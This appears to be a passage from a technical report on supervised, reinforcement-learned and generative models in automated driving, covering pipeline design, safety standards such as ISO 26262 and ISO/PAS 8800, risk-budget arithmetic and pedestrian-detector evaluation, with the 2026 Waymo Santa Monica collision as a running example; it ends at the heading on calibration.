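# Supervised, reinforcement-learned and generative models in safety-critical driving functions

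## Driving functions, kinds of model and the basic safety terms

Driverless taxis and cars with driver assistance depend on machine-learned models. These are programs whose behaviour comes from numerical parameters that a training procedure fits to data, whereas older software followed rules that engineers wrote by hand. The models find pedestrians in camera images, forecast where other traffic will go and choose the car's own path. These functions are safety-critical because a wrong output can injure someone. Some of the models learn from examples that people have labelled, some from recordings of human driving and some from a numerical reward. Others learn a probability distribution and draw samples from it. The training method affects how a model fails and what evidence its maker can offer that it is safe.

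On the morning of 23 January 2026, a driverless Jaguar operated by the robotaxi company Waymo was passing a queue of cars near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. A nine-year-old got out of the last car and hurried into the road between that car and the Chevrolet Suburban in front of it. The Jaguar, travelling at 17 mph, braked but struck her, and she reported minor injuries. This account comes from the US National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), which does not give a probable cause. Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) adds that the system detected the child as soon as she began to emerge, and that the car had slowed to under 6 mph when it hit her.

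### From sensor data to braking

*The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) describes the textbook arrangement of models inside the car as a pipeline of perception, prediction, planning and control.

Perception estimates what is around the vehicle. A learned perception model takes camera images, radar returns or lidar points (distances measured by laser) and outputs the area where the car can drive and a list of objects, each with a class, position and velocity. In Santa Monica, the first usable input may have been only a head or a leg beside the Suburban. The right output would have been an object classed as "pedestrian", with its position and a velocity towards the Jaguar's lane.

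Prediction uses that list, each object's recent motion and usually a map to forecast where each object will be over the next several seconds. A learned predictor often outputs several possible outcomes with probabilities, such as the child running on, stopping or turning back. In this case it has almost no recorded motion to use, because the child has been visible for only a fraction of a second.

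The planning module combines the forecasts with the route and the car's own speed, and outputs a trajectory, a timed sequence of positions for the car to follow. Once the child was in view, the module had roughly to decide how hard to brake and whether to steer. But it had also set the car's speed of 17 mph as it approached the queue. It could have chosen a lower speed only if something in the system represented the chance of a child whom no sensor could yet detect.

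Control turns the trajectory into steering, throttle and brake commands, often using a conventional feedback controller with no learning in it. At 17 mph a car covers 7.6 metres a second, so it travels about three quarters of a metre for every tenth of a second the chain takes.

Not everyone divides the driving task the same way. A UN expert document on AI in vehicle safety systems, summarised by the regulation tracker GlobalAutoRegs, splits it into sensing and perception, planning and decision, and control, with no separate category for prediction.

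Separate modules make debugging easier, and engineers can replace one without changing the rest, but problems arise where the modules connect. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey, *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, that a perception team may improve a detection score that has little to do with good planning, and that a predictor may produce futures the planner cannot use. Whatever the perception module leaves off its list is also lost to every later stage. If the detector drops a half-hidden shape because its confidence is too low, the planner cannot slow down for it.

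An end-to-end system addresses this interface problem by using one trained network, or a jointly trained chain of networks, to turn sensor data into a driving plan. Training optimises the whole system for the final driving output, so it can use an error in the trajectory to correct the layers that process the image. The narrowest version has no intermediate outputs. *Towards Safer Autonomous Driving in an Open World* (2026) gives the example of CIL, a network that maps a camera image, some measurements and a command such as "turn left" directly to an action. After a collision, an investigator of such a system would find no "pedestrian" entry in the log, and so could not easily tell whether the network had failed to detect a child or had detected the child and chosen a bad action.

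Most current designs are less opaque than that. Guan and colleagues stress that "end-to-end" no longer means "without structure". UniAD, an influential research system, still performs detection, tracking, mapping and prediction inside the network, but trains them together to support planning. Other systems learn object detection or depth estimation as side tasks. An assessor can inspect the outputs of these side tasks, but the plan may not depend on them.

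### What each kind of model optimises

The usual names for models come from what training minimizes or maximizes. In the formulas below, $\theta$ stands for the model's adjustable parameters.

A supervised model reproduces given answers. For each input $x_i$ (say, a street image) someone has supplied the answer $y_i$ (boxes around the pedestrians), and training reduces the average error $L$ between the model's output and that answer:

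$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} L\big(f_\theta(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

Imitation learning uses the same formula with a different kind of answer. The input is what the vehicle observed, $o_i$, and the answer is what a human driver did next, $a_i$. The result is a policy $\pi_\theta$, a learned mapping from what the vehicle observes to what it does:

$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} L\big(\pi_\theta(o_i),\, a_i\big)$$

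The error here measures distance from the human's path, which is only a stand-in for good driving. This loss would score two trajectories the same if they were equally far from the human's. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) note in *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* that one such trajectory can be smooth while the other brakes and accelerates hard for no reason.

Reinforcement learning (RL) has no answer sheet. The policy acts, usually in a simulator, and receives a reward $r_t$ at each step, for instance a little for progress and a large penalty for a collision. Training maximises the expected discounted sum:

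$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^{t} r_t\Big]$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much weight later rewards get. If the policy makes ten decisions a second, a collision five seconds ahead keeps about 60 per cent of its weight with $\gamma = 0.99$ but only about half of one per cent with $\gamma = 0.9$, so a policy trained with the lower value has almost no reason to slow down early. The expectation is taken over situations that the policy itself brings about, so RL can train on recovery from the policy's own mistakes, but this training has to happen where those mistakes do no harm.

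A generative model learns a probability distribution. Training makes the recorded data as likely as possible under the model, and in use the model draws a sample:

$$\max_\theta \; \sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p_\theta(y_i \mid x_i), \qquad \text{then} \quad y \sim p_\theta(\,\cdot \mid x)$$

A generative model's sample can be a sentence, a video or a trajectory. Many recent planners are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step until a plausible trajectory remains. *UnsDrive* (2026) cites DiffusionDrive as one such planner. Training uses the denoising error as a proxy for the likelihood, which is hard to compute directly.

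### Why the kinds overlap

These categories can overlap, because "supervised" and "reinforcement" refer to a training signal, while "generative" refers to what the model represents and puts out. Official lists sometimes blur this distinction. The UN document mentioned above lists transformers (a network design), generative AI and reinforcement learning side by side as "approaches". A draft amendment to the international AI vocabulary, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2025), separates the two. It defines a generative system by its aim of producing new content, and self-supervised learning by its training signal, with supervised algorithms run on unlabelled data and labels taken from the data itself. A language model that learns to predict the next word of a text fits both definitions.

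Supervised and generative models also overlap mathematically. Minimising squared error is the same as maximising likelihood under a bell curve of fixed width, so an ordinary supervised regressor already has a crude likelihood objective. In practice, the models differ in how they handle several possible outcomes. If children in the training data stopped half the time and ran on half the time, a regressor trained on squared error will forecast a movement halfway between the two, which hardly any child made. A good generative model represents both possibilities and samples one or the other.

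NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) is a single planner that combines supervised learning, reinforcement learning (RL) and generative modelling. It is a vision-language-action model (VLA), a generative model that produces driving actions from images and text. It takes images from several cameras and the car's recent motion, and outputs a short piece of reasoning followed by 64 waypoints, ten per second, covering roughly the next six seconds. The developers started with a vision-language model, a network that generates text about images, already trained on 3.7 million question-and-answer examples about the physical world. They trained it to produce trajectories, then fine-tuned it with supervision on driving scenes paired with explanations of the driver's decision. They then applied RL, with rewards for the quality of the reasoning, for agreement between reasoning and action, and for the trajectory.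 In the vehicle, a decoder trained by flow matching (a close relative of diffusion) generates the final path. "Supervised", "reinforcement-learned" and "generative" are all correct labels for this system, but each leaves out most of what an assessor needs to know.

Yang and colleagues describe this order, imitation first and refinement afterwards, as the common recipe for end-to-end driving. The refinement often includes a penalty for straying too far from the imitation-trained policy, so the human recordings continue to influence the model while the reward changes it. *SimWAM* (2026) applies the reward directly to the part of the network that generates continuous trajectories.

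### Four questions that place a model

Since the names settle so little, it is more useful to ask four things about any model.

Knowing what signal trained a model at each stage helps to trace its weaknesses, which can come from the labels, the habits of the recorded drivers or a badly chosen reward. A later stage can also weaken something the model learned earlier.

Models differ in whether their output is fixed or sampled. A typical detector returns the same bounding boxes each time it is given the same image. A planner that samples its output may brake on one run and steer on the next, even with the same input, so a single passed test reflects only one draw from the distribution of possible outputs. Some systems sample several candidate trajectories and use a separate scoring function to pick the best. This reduces the variation, but the candidates may still differ between runs.

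A model operates in closed loop when its actions affect its next inputs. If a planner drifts slightly from the lane centre, the next image it receives is slightly unfamiliar, so it may drift further, and a series of small errors can take the car off the road. A detector does not move the car itself, but its missed detections affect the planner's input.

Models also differ in whether they run in the vehicle or only in development. A world model, a generative model that simulates how a driving scene continues after a given action, may run only in a data centre. Its errors can still affect vehicles on the road through a planner trained in it or a test result it produced.

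| Model | Training signal | Output | Do its actions affect its next inputs? | Where it runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian detector | Labelled images | Fixed | Only through the planner | Vehicle |
| Motion predictor | Recorded paths of other road users | Fixed or sampled | Only through the planner | Vehicle |
| *Alpamayo-R1* | Text and image data, then driving examples, then reward | Sampled | Yes | Vehicle (road tests) |
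| World model used as a simulator | Likelihood of recorded driving video | Sampled | Yes, generated frames feed back in | Development |

The answers apply to one version of a model. According to the same UN document, regulated vehicle safety systems do not learn in the field, and retraining produces a new version that the manufacturer has to validate again.

### Faults, insufficiencies and who is driving

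Safety engineers distinguish two ways a vehicle can be dangerous. Functional safety, covered by ISO 26262, is freedom from unreasonable risk caused by faults in electronics or software, such as a camera that stops sending images or a bug that swaps two coordinates. Safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), covered by ISO 21448, is freedom from unreasonable risk caused by a function that is not good enough even when nothing is broken. A detector that runs as built but fails to recognise a child half hidden by an SUV has a performance insufficiency. Learned models can have both kinds of problem, and BSI's *Road vehicles safety and artificial intelligence* shows that ISO/PAS 8800, the automotive document on AI, covers both.

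The Santa Monica investigation mostly concerns the second kind. NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), the notice that opened the US road safety regulator's inquiry, does not name a suspect component. The regulator wants to know whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" close to a school at drop-off time, and what behaviour Waymo intended there.

That intention is tied to the operational design domain (ODD), the operating conditions for which a system is specifically designed. BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023) lists environmental, geographical and time-of-day restrictions among these conditions. The crash happened in a school zone with a 25 mph limit, about 40 feet beyond the end of a 15 mph zone. An operator could include such streets in the ODD, exclude them, or exclude them only while children are arriving, and each choice changes what the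 models must do well.

How dangerous a model's error is also depends on who is driving. With driver assistance, a human remains responsible throughout. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), which governs assistance systems that both steer and control speed, requires the driver to keep supervising. An automated driving system performs the entire driving task within its ODD. If the same pedestrian detector misses a child, an attentive driver may still brake in an assisted car, but in an empty robotaxi only another part of the system can. *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems*, a joint text by ISO and the engineers' association SAE International, published by iTeh Standards, defines levels of automation from 0 to 5. Driver assistance covers levels 1 and 2, automated driving covers levels 3 to 5, and Waymo describes its cars as level 4. The level depends on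 the role the design assigns to the human, so a driver who ignores the road in a level 2 car is still the driver. Automatic emergency braking falls outside the scale because it intervenes only for a moment.

Rules for automated driving are newer than those for assistance. A draft UN regulation on approving automated driving systems went out to governments on 30 July 2026 and will be considered adopted unless more than a fifth of the treaty's parties object within six months (United Nations, 2026). A parallel proposal for a global technical regulation, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a new UN Global Technical Regulation* (2026), would require manufacturers to write a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated context. The law firm Sidley notes in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) that the draft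 also ties the safety case to monitoring in service, so that manufacturers update their list of hazards based on what happens on the road.

A safety case for the Santa Monica scene might claim that the car avoids or softens collisions with pedestrians who step out from behind stopped vehicles, at the speeds it drives on such streets. Detection tests, simulated encounters and track trials would then support that claim. The case could also include Waymo's published model-based estimate that a fully attentive human in the same situation would have hit the child at about 14 mph, compared with under 6 mph for the robotaxi. Taken at face value, this is good evidence about braking once the child was visible. However, the comparison seems to take the 17 mph approach speed as given, and a careful driver might have passed that queue more slowly, so the safety case would need separate evidence that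 the approach speed was acceptable.

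## Setting safety requirements before choosing a model

A claim in a safety case needs a condition that a test can check. Engineers derive that condition by starting with the vehicle. They identify how the whole driving function could injure someone, state what the car must avoid, decide how much of the tolerable risk the learned component may account for, and turn that share into a measurable requirement. They can do this before deciding whether the component will be supervised, reinforcement-learned or generative. A team that picks its model first is likely to base its requirements on the metric usually reported for that kind of model.

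### From hazard to requirement

Hazard analysis pairs a traffic scenario with something the vehicle might wrongly do in it. Pedestrian emergency braking has two obvious pairs. In one, a pedestrian steps into the lane and the car brakes too late or not at all. In the other, the lane is clear but the car brakes hard in front of following traffic.

Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*, describe how BMW set safety requirements before choosing a model for its first level 3 system, which drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. They leave out causes at this stage, because false braking is the same hazard whether a misclassified object, a software bug or a flipped bit in memory triggers it. They also leave out rain where it only makes a failure more likely, and add it later, when they estimate how often failures happen. This keeps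 the list of scenarios manageable, though they concede that they know of no method that can be relied on to find every hazard.

A team can accept the risk from a hazard if that risk would be small even if the car got the scenario wrong every time. It can also change the product, for instance by keeping robotaxis off school streets at drop-off time. Werling and colleagues expect changing the product to reduce risk the most, but they note that human drivers may also crash less in the narrower domain, so a system that has to beat them faces a stricter target.

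Under ISO 26262, a hazard that needs no special safety process gets the label QM, for quality management. For any other hazard, the team writes a safety goal, such as "the car shall avoid colliding with a pedestrian who enters its lane". The goal carries an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL) from A to D, with D the most demanding. The level depends on how severe the injury could be, how often the situation arises and how well a driver could control it. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017) explains that every requirement derived from the goal inherits its level. For software, the ASIL determines how rigorous the development methods must be. It does not set a permitted error rate for a neural network, so the team has to work that out separately.

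### How three documents divide the work

ISO 26262 deals with departures from the specified function. In an example from Werling and colleagues, if nobody specified that the car should slow down for potholes, the analysis will never flag a car that doesn't. The same would apply to a robotaxi that passes a school queue at 17 mph because nobody specified a lower speed. Under the standard, engineers are also expected to fix every error they find, which isn't possible in perception. If the requirement is to detect pedestrians within 50 metres with a position error of at most one metre, enough testing will always turn up violations.

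ISO 21448, the standard on safety of the intended functionality, covers both gaps, at least in principle. The scope of its second edition, now in preparation, includes poor specification of what the vehicle should do as well as poor performance by its parts. For driving automation at level 3 and above, the current edition suggests breaking a vehicle-level risk target down into component targets, but Werling and colleagues find its guidance on how to do this vague.

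ISO/PAS 8800 applies once safety requirements have been assigned to the AI system. Its introduction leaves hazard and risk analysis to the vehicle-level standards. Werling and colleagues object that the document therefore starts from a component-level target that nobody has yet derived for level 3 systems. BMW had to do this step itself, using statistical models of the components and simulations of how their errors combine.

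Safety requirements are easier to meet for driver assistance. A lane-keeping system can limit its steering force without complex perception, and the driver can correct a gentle drift. Werling and colleagues suggest that one lane-keeping failure per 1,000 hours might then be acceptable, and a manufacturer can demonstrate that rate on the road.

Setting safety requirements is also iterative. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025), a case study of a model that estimates battery charge, calls for repeated feedback between the AI system and the safety concept of the surrounding system. If no available detector can meet its share of the budget, the vehicle's designers have to lower the speed, add a sensor or narrow the ODD.

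### What ISO/PAS 8800 covers, and for which models

ISO published the specification in December 2024. Its introduction describes the guidance as "not restricted to specific AI methods or specific vehicle functions". ISO's catalogue entry gives a narrower scope, with a focus on machine learning but no details of particular methods such as deep neural networks.

According to the contents list, section 6.5, on types of AI models, and section 6.6, on the AI technologies of a machine-learned model, start on the same page, and the next section starts on the page after. That leaves room for basic concepts but little room for criteria for choosing between a detector, an RL policy and a diffusion planner.

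Clause 9 covers the derivation of requirements and opens with a general workflow. As *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) summarises it, the inputs include:

- the functional requirements and the safety requirements allocated to the AI system
- a definition of the input space, meaning the range of inputs the model must handle
- the desired safety properties
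- safety analyses of the AI system and insufficiencies found in operation

Section 9.5, which its heading limits to supervised machine learning, then refines these requirements over about ten pages. It covers how to manage uncertainty, refine the input space, restrict output insufficiencies (outputs that aren't good enough), and choose metrics and thresholds.

The August 2024 draft and the published contents list give the same heading for 9.5. The draft also limited the example safety argument in Annex B.2 to supervised learning. The published list gives only a general title for Annex B, "Example assurance argument structure for an AI system", with no subheadings, so it does not show whether that limit remains. Anyone reusing the argument for another kind of model would need to check the annex.

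Clause 10, on selecting AI technologies and measures, is about six pages long, and Annex G adds about fifteen more on architecture and development. The draft's headings for that annex include redundancy, robust learning, confidence calibration, distribution shift and monitoring. Many of these topics apply to any neural network, but no heading in the published contents mentions reinforcement learning or generative models.

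A developer of an RL policy can still use the general workflow, but has to replace the parts that rely on known correct answers. The developer must define unsafe behaviour independently of the reward, because a policy with a high average reward can still take a disastrous action in rare cases. The input space is also harder to define, because the policy's own actions affect which situations it encounters.

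Since a generative model's output can vary between runs, its developer has to decide whether a safety requirement applies to every sample, to the sample the car acts on, or to the probability of an unsafe sample. *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2026) finds that ISO/PAS 8800 has only a few short sections on value alignment, meaning whether a model acts as people intend. The paper concludes that both this standard and ISO 21448 are incomplete for language models in vehicles. The company that trained the base model may also hold some of the safety evidence, so the carmaker has to agree with that supplier on who provides what.

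ISO has begun work on a replacement. The first part was still a preliminary item in March 2026, but on 7 October ISO registered two parts as projects for full International Standards. *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1* will define terms and concepts. *Part 2* will set technology-independent requirements, which later parts will refine for specific methods. This structure could accommodate RL and generative models, but neither registered part includes a commitment to cover them. In June 2026, DIN, the German standards body, started work on a companion report with worked examples, *Application of ISO PAS 8800 to automotive use cases*.

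### Classifying the technology and its use

ISO/IEC TR 5469, a cross-industry technical report, offers a way to decide how far existing safety methods can be applied to AI. It classifies AI by both its role and how well existing methods can assure its safety. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024) reproduces the report's text. The driving examples below are illustrative.

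| Usage level | Role of the AI | Driving example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | In the safety-related system; can make automated decisions | Pedestrian detector that triggers braking |
| A2 | In the safety-related system; makes no automated decisions | Model that diagnoses a dirty camera |
| B1 | Development only; the resulting function can make automated decisions | World model used to train a planner |
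| B2 | Development only; no automated decisions by the function | Model used to develop a driver information display |
| C | Outside the safety function, but can affect it indirectly | Speed adviser that changes how often emergency braking is needed |
| D | No effect on the safety function, because of separation | Isolated voice assistant |

The other axis has three technology classes. Engineers can develop and review a Class I technology under existing functional safety standards. Those standards only partly cover Class II, but engineers can identify additional methods to achieve the necessary risk reduction. For Class III, no known set of methods was sufficient when the report was published. At level D, the existing concepts are sufficient for every class because the AI cannot affect the safety function. At all other levels, the scheme permits only offline learning during development.

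Parts of one component can belong to different classes. The C++ libraries that run a neural network may be Class I, while the report considers deep learning models more likely to be Class II or III. Knowing that a component uses deep learning is therefore not enough to determine its class. A developer who wants to treat a planner as Class II has to specify the properties the planner needs and the methods that would demonstrate them.

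The scheme also limits what a team can gain by adding a separate emergency brake. If the brake is built without AI and becomes the safety function, a learned planner outside it still affects how often the brake has to act, which is the report's example of level C. A Class III planner would therefore still have no accepted route.

ISO/PAS 8800 does not use these labels, but its introduction relates its guidance to levels A1, A2 and C. A generative simulator used only in development would fall under level B. ISO/PAS 8800 has a clause on confidence in development tools, but its scope excludes specific guidelines for software tools that use AI.

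TR 5469 will be succeeded by TS 22440, a technical specification with separate parts for requirements, guidance and examples. According to BSI, it will apply to all types of AI technology unless it specifies otherwise, and will include specific details on machine learning. ISO/IEC registered the requirements part in May 2024, and DIN's *Artificial intelligence* lists it as a project. The examples part is ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, and the comment period on its committee draft closed on 11 April 2026.

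### A risk budget for pedestrian braking

None of these documents supplies the number itself. For hazards that arise in short encounters, Werling and colleagues calculate the injury rate as

$$\lambda_{\text{injury}} = \lambda_s \cdot p_b \cdot p_c \cdot p_i$$

where $\lambda_s$ is how often the scenario occurs per hour, $p_b$ the probability that the car behaves dangerously in it, $p_c$ the probability that a collision follows and $p_i$ the probability that the collision causes an injury. The team starts with a tolerable injury rate and solves for $p_b$.

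In their illustrative statistics, human drivers cause 150 severe or fatal injuries in a billion hours, or $1.5 \times 10^{-7}$ per hour. Suppose a driverless car must be three times safer, which leaves $5 \times 10^{-8}$. The team gives a fifth of that, $10^{-8}$, to pedestrians who step into the lane. If one dangerous miss in ten ends in a severe or fatal injury, the car may have $10^{-7}$ dangerous misses per hour. A dangerous miss here means an encounter in which the car fails to brake in time. If such encounters happen once in 1,000 hours, then

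$$p_b \le \frac{10^{-7}\ \text{misses per hour}}{10^{-3}\ \text{encounters per hour}} = 10^{-4}\ \text{misses per encounter}$$

The limit of one failure in 10,000 encounters applies to a particular ODD. On streets where pedestrians step out ten times as often, the same hourly risk limit allows only one failure in 100,000 encounters. At the original encounter rate, an assisted car may fail in one encounter in 1,000, provided the driver stays attentive enough to catch nine misses out of ten.

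The $10^{-4}$ budget also has to cover the whole chain from sensors to brakes, so the detector gets only part of it. Redundant sensors can make that part easier to meet. Werling and colleagues consider three sensors that miss 0, 1 and 2 of 1,000 pedestrians, in a car that brakes when at least two sensors report one. If the sensors fail independently, the combined miss probability is about $1.1 \times 10^{-5}$. But a child behind an SUV may be hidden from camera, lidar and radar at once. If that happened in one encounter in 5,000, the resulting miss probability would be twice the entire budget.

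Testing the finished car as a black box would require about 30,000 representative encounters with no misses to support a miss rate of at most $10^{-4}$ per encounter with 95 per cent confidence. At one encounter per 1,000 hours, that would take 30 million hours of ordinary driving, so most of the evidence has to come from staged or simulated encounters and from component tests.

The limit on false braking needs a different unit, a rate per hour of driving, because the car can brake for nothing at any moment. If the limit were $10^{-5}$ per hour and the system processed ten images a second, any one of which could trigger the brakes, the false-alarm probability per image could be at most about $3 \times 10^{-10}$. Designers usually avoid such a strict per-image limit by requiring agreement over several images before the car brakes.

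### Requirements on sequences of behaviour

Even for a detector, it is difficult to convert a safety requirement for whole encounters into one for single outputs. Suppose a detector misses a pedestrian in 10 per cent of images, and the car can no longer stop in time after five misses in a row. If the misses are independent, the probability of missing the pedestrian in all five images of a given run is $0.1^5 = 10^{-5}$. If they all have the same cause, such as dark clothing at night, the probability is 0.1. The same per-image miss rate can thus give probabilities that differ by a factor of 10,000. *Functional Safety and AI technologies* (Egawa and Mariani, 2022) accordingly lists performance measures at the level of pixels, images, sequences and whole datasets. A per-image error rate is still meaningful for a detector, because each image has a correct answer.

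A planner's outputs often can't be judged right or wrong individually. For example, a car travelling at 7.6 metres a second (17 mph) with a pedestrian standing in its lane 10 metres ahead needs 4.8 metres to stop if it brakes at 6 metres per second squared. The planner makes a new plan every tenth of a second, and each plan is to continue at the same speed for a tenth of a second and then brake. The car carries out only the first tenth of a second of each plan before a new one replaces it, so it never brakes. The first six plans would each stop the car short of the pedestrian, but the seventh would end in a collision, even though it differs from the others only in when the planner made it.

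A planner that samples its outputs can also fail by switching between manoeuvres that are each safe on their own. Braking in the lane and steering around a pedestrian may both be safe, but a planner that switches between them every tenth of a second may achieve neither.

Limiting the error rate per output would require deciding which single outputs count as errors, which is often impossible, as the braking example shows. A five-second encounter contains 50 outputs, so if any error could be fatal, each output would need an error probability of no more than $2 \times 10^{-6}$ to keep the total below $10^{-4}$. That rate would also have to hold in every situation the planner's own driving leads to, and a test on recorded human driving contains few of those.

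A rule that every plan must leave the car able to stop is a partial exception. It constrains each output and would reject the seventh plan above. It works because it is already a condition on what happens next, and it depends on assumptions about how the pedestrian will move. The rule is useful as a check while driving, but it doesn't measure how often the whole system fails.

The planner's requirement therefore has to cover the whole sequence of observations $o$ and actions $a$ that its policy $\pi$ produces in an encounter:

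$$P_\pi\big(\text{dangerous outcome in } o_1, a_1, \dots, o_T, a_T \mid \text{encounter}\big) \le p_{\text{plan}}$$

Here $p_{\text{plan}}$ is the planner's share of the $10^{-4}$. To make this requirement testable, the team must state which encounters count, how often each variant occurs, how other road users react, and which outcomes are dangerous. The test should use the same sampling settings and computing delay as the deployed system. It should begin several seconds before the pedestrian becomes visible, so that it covers the approach speed as well as the braking.

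## Judging supervised perception models

Testers usually score a pedestrian detector per image or per object, while the safety requirement limits the rate of dangerous misses per encounter. An assessor has to work out how well the scores predict that rate.

### From pixels and points to scored boxes

A detector receives a camera image as a grid of pixel values and a lidar sweep as a list of 3D points. A neural network turns either input into features, which are numbers that summarise what each small region contains. *Vehicular Multi-Object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures* (Motro and Ghosh, 2019) describes a common design in which the network then scores many overlapping candidate regions by how likely each is to contain an object. Several regions usually fit the same pedestrian, so the software keeps the one with the highest score and deletes those that overlap it. This step can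 also delete a second pedestrian standing close behind the first.

Many newer detectors use a fixed set of object queries instead of candidate regions. *Query2Uncertainty* (Beemelmanns, Nekrasov and colleagues, 2026) trained a camera detector and a lidar detector with 900 queries each. Each query collects information from the features and produces class scores, a position, a size, a heading and a velocity. In either design, a tracker then links boxes from successive frames into one object with a history.

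Each box comes with a confidence score between 0 and 1. The software passes on boxes above a chosen threshold and discards the rest.

### Trading misses against false alarms

Lowering the threshold raises recall, the share of real objects that the detector reports, but usually lowers precision, the share of reported objects that are real. Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026) measured this trade-off in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*. They set thresholds for an existing detector, YOLOv8x, so that it would miss no more than 20 per cent of labelled objects in an average image. On DAWN, a set of real traffic photographs in fog, rain, snow and sand, the detector produced 1.6 to 6.2 false alarms per image. On night images from BDD100K, a large driving dataset, it produced 43 to 117. Even with this many false alarms, it could still miss up to a fifth of the objects, although many labelled objects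 are too far away to matter for braking.

The best threshold depends on what the two errors cost. Suppose a false alarm costs 1 and a miss costs $\lambda$. Keeping a box that has probability $p$ of being real costs $1-p$ on average, while dropping it costs $\lambda p$. Keeping it is therefore the cheaper choice when

$$p \ge \frac{1}{1+\lambda}$$

If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the car should act on any detection with at least a 1 per cent chance of being real. Taylor and colleagues base their decision rule on this calculation. The calculation needs trustworthy probabilities, and in traffic how bad each error is also changes from moment to moment, because a needless stop is worse with a lorry close behind.

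*Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) treats false positives mainly as a source of uncomfortable rides and false negatives as the primary safety concern. That ranking is right for a pedestrian directly ahead, but persistent false alarms can slow a car a great deal. In *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026) found that a lidar pipeline tracked a non-existent object for 19 seconds, about 20 to 25 metres ahead of a car travelling at 8 metres a second (about 29 km/h). They calculated that responding to it would have reduced the car's speed by about 26 km/h. The recorded car did not brake for the object, but if it had, a following driver would have had no reason to expect the slowdown.

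Published comparisons mostly use mean average precision (mAP), which combines precision and recall over all confidence thresholds and averages the result over object classes. It therefore does not give the miss rate at the threshold the car will use. It also gives a parked car 50 metres away in the next lane the same weight as a vehicle 10 metres ahead on a collision course. *Evaluating Object (mis)Detection from a Safety and Reliability Perspective* (Ceccarelli and Montecchi, 2022) compared nine detectors on the nuScenes driving dataset, weighting objects by distance, direction and relative speed. In several settings, the detector with the best unweighted score did not have the best weighted score. An assessor should ask for the miss rate and the false-alarm rate at the deployed threshold, counted over the objects that could affect the car's path.

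### Distribution shift

A detector learns whatever patterns separate pedestrians from background in its training images, and some of those patterns disappear in the dark or in fog. Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, trained five detectors on 12,424 clear daytime images from BDD100K and tested them without adaptation on ACDC, a dataset of fog, rain, snow and night scenes. The largest fall in mAP, 62.9 per cent relative to the clear-weather score, came at night. Different cameras and roads in the two datasets may account for some of that fall. Testing the detectors on clear-weather images from the same source as ACDC would separate these effects from the effect of darkness.

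Distribution shift appears in test data as a difference in performance between conditions, which an overall average can hide. The detector that Taylor and colleagues studied missed 28 to 36 per cent of objects at night, with the same network and threshold used on clear days, when the threshold was calibrated. The assessor therefore needs separate results for each condition in the ODD, with enough examples in each to support a conclusion.

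### Rare and unlabelled objects

Mahin and colleagues found that bus detection was the most sensitive to bad conditions. A plausible cause is that buses made up only 1.6 per cent of the labelled objects in the clear-weather training set. However, the fog images contained just 23 buses, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

Objects with no class in the model's label set are harder to test for. A closed-set model must give every lidar point one of its known labels, so it may label fallen cargo as road or vegetation. An ordinary test set will not reveal this error if its annotators used the same list of classes, because missing unlabelled cargo does not lower the score.

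In *DriveOSS*, Yan, Bhanderi and colleagues (2026) test models on objects outside the 19 classes used for training. Their 12,661 lidar frames include scenes with ladders, shopping carts, cardboard boxes and other such objects. Models give each lidar point an anomaly score. One measure is the share of ordinary points that a model wrongly flags when the threshold is set to catch 95 per cent of the points on unknown objects. Yan and colleagues conclude that unseen objects remain a major challenge for current systems.

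This is probably because unknown objects account for so few of the points. In the scenes that contain them, they produce about 190 points per frame, whereas a 128-beam lidar can return around 100,000 points in a sweep. Wrongly flagging 1 per cent of the ordinary points would produce about 1,000 false detections for every 190 real points.

### Label errors

Both training and testing depend on labels that people can get wrong. *Data Annotation Quality Problems in AI-Enabled Perception System Development* (2025), an interview study, traces errors to unclear requirements, tired annotators and the lack of a feedback loop to stop mistakes from recurring. One interviewee warned that bounding boxes drawn too small cause trouble in collision avoidance.

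KITTI, one of the oldest and most used driving datasets, has many label errors. *From Label Error Detection to Correction* (2025) found that at least 18 per cent of its pedestrian annotations were missing or inaccurate. *From Model Uncertainty to Human Attention* (2026) reports a manual check of 97 KITTI images that removed 41 of the original 566 boxes and added 430, for a total of 955. Nearly all the added boxes were for cars, most of them partly hidden, distant or cut off at the edge of the image.

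If an annotator fails to label a half-hidden car, the test records a false alarm when the detector finds the car and no miss when the detector overlooks it too. The benchmark is therefore least reliable for partly hidden objects, which include safety-critical cases such as a child stepping out between parked vehicles. Apparent false alarms with high confidence scores are a useful sign of label errors, and a reviewer should check them before counting them against the detector.

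Counts of label errors also depend on how the errors are defined. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) divides them into missing boxes, misaligned boxes and wrong classes, and notes that the split between missing and misaligned depends strongly on how much overlap the matching rule requires. Relabelling may not fix these errors either. In the experiments in *From Label Error Detection to Correction*, up to 66 per cent of the errors remained undetected, and poor annotators could introduce more errors than they fixed.

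### Overconfidence and calibration

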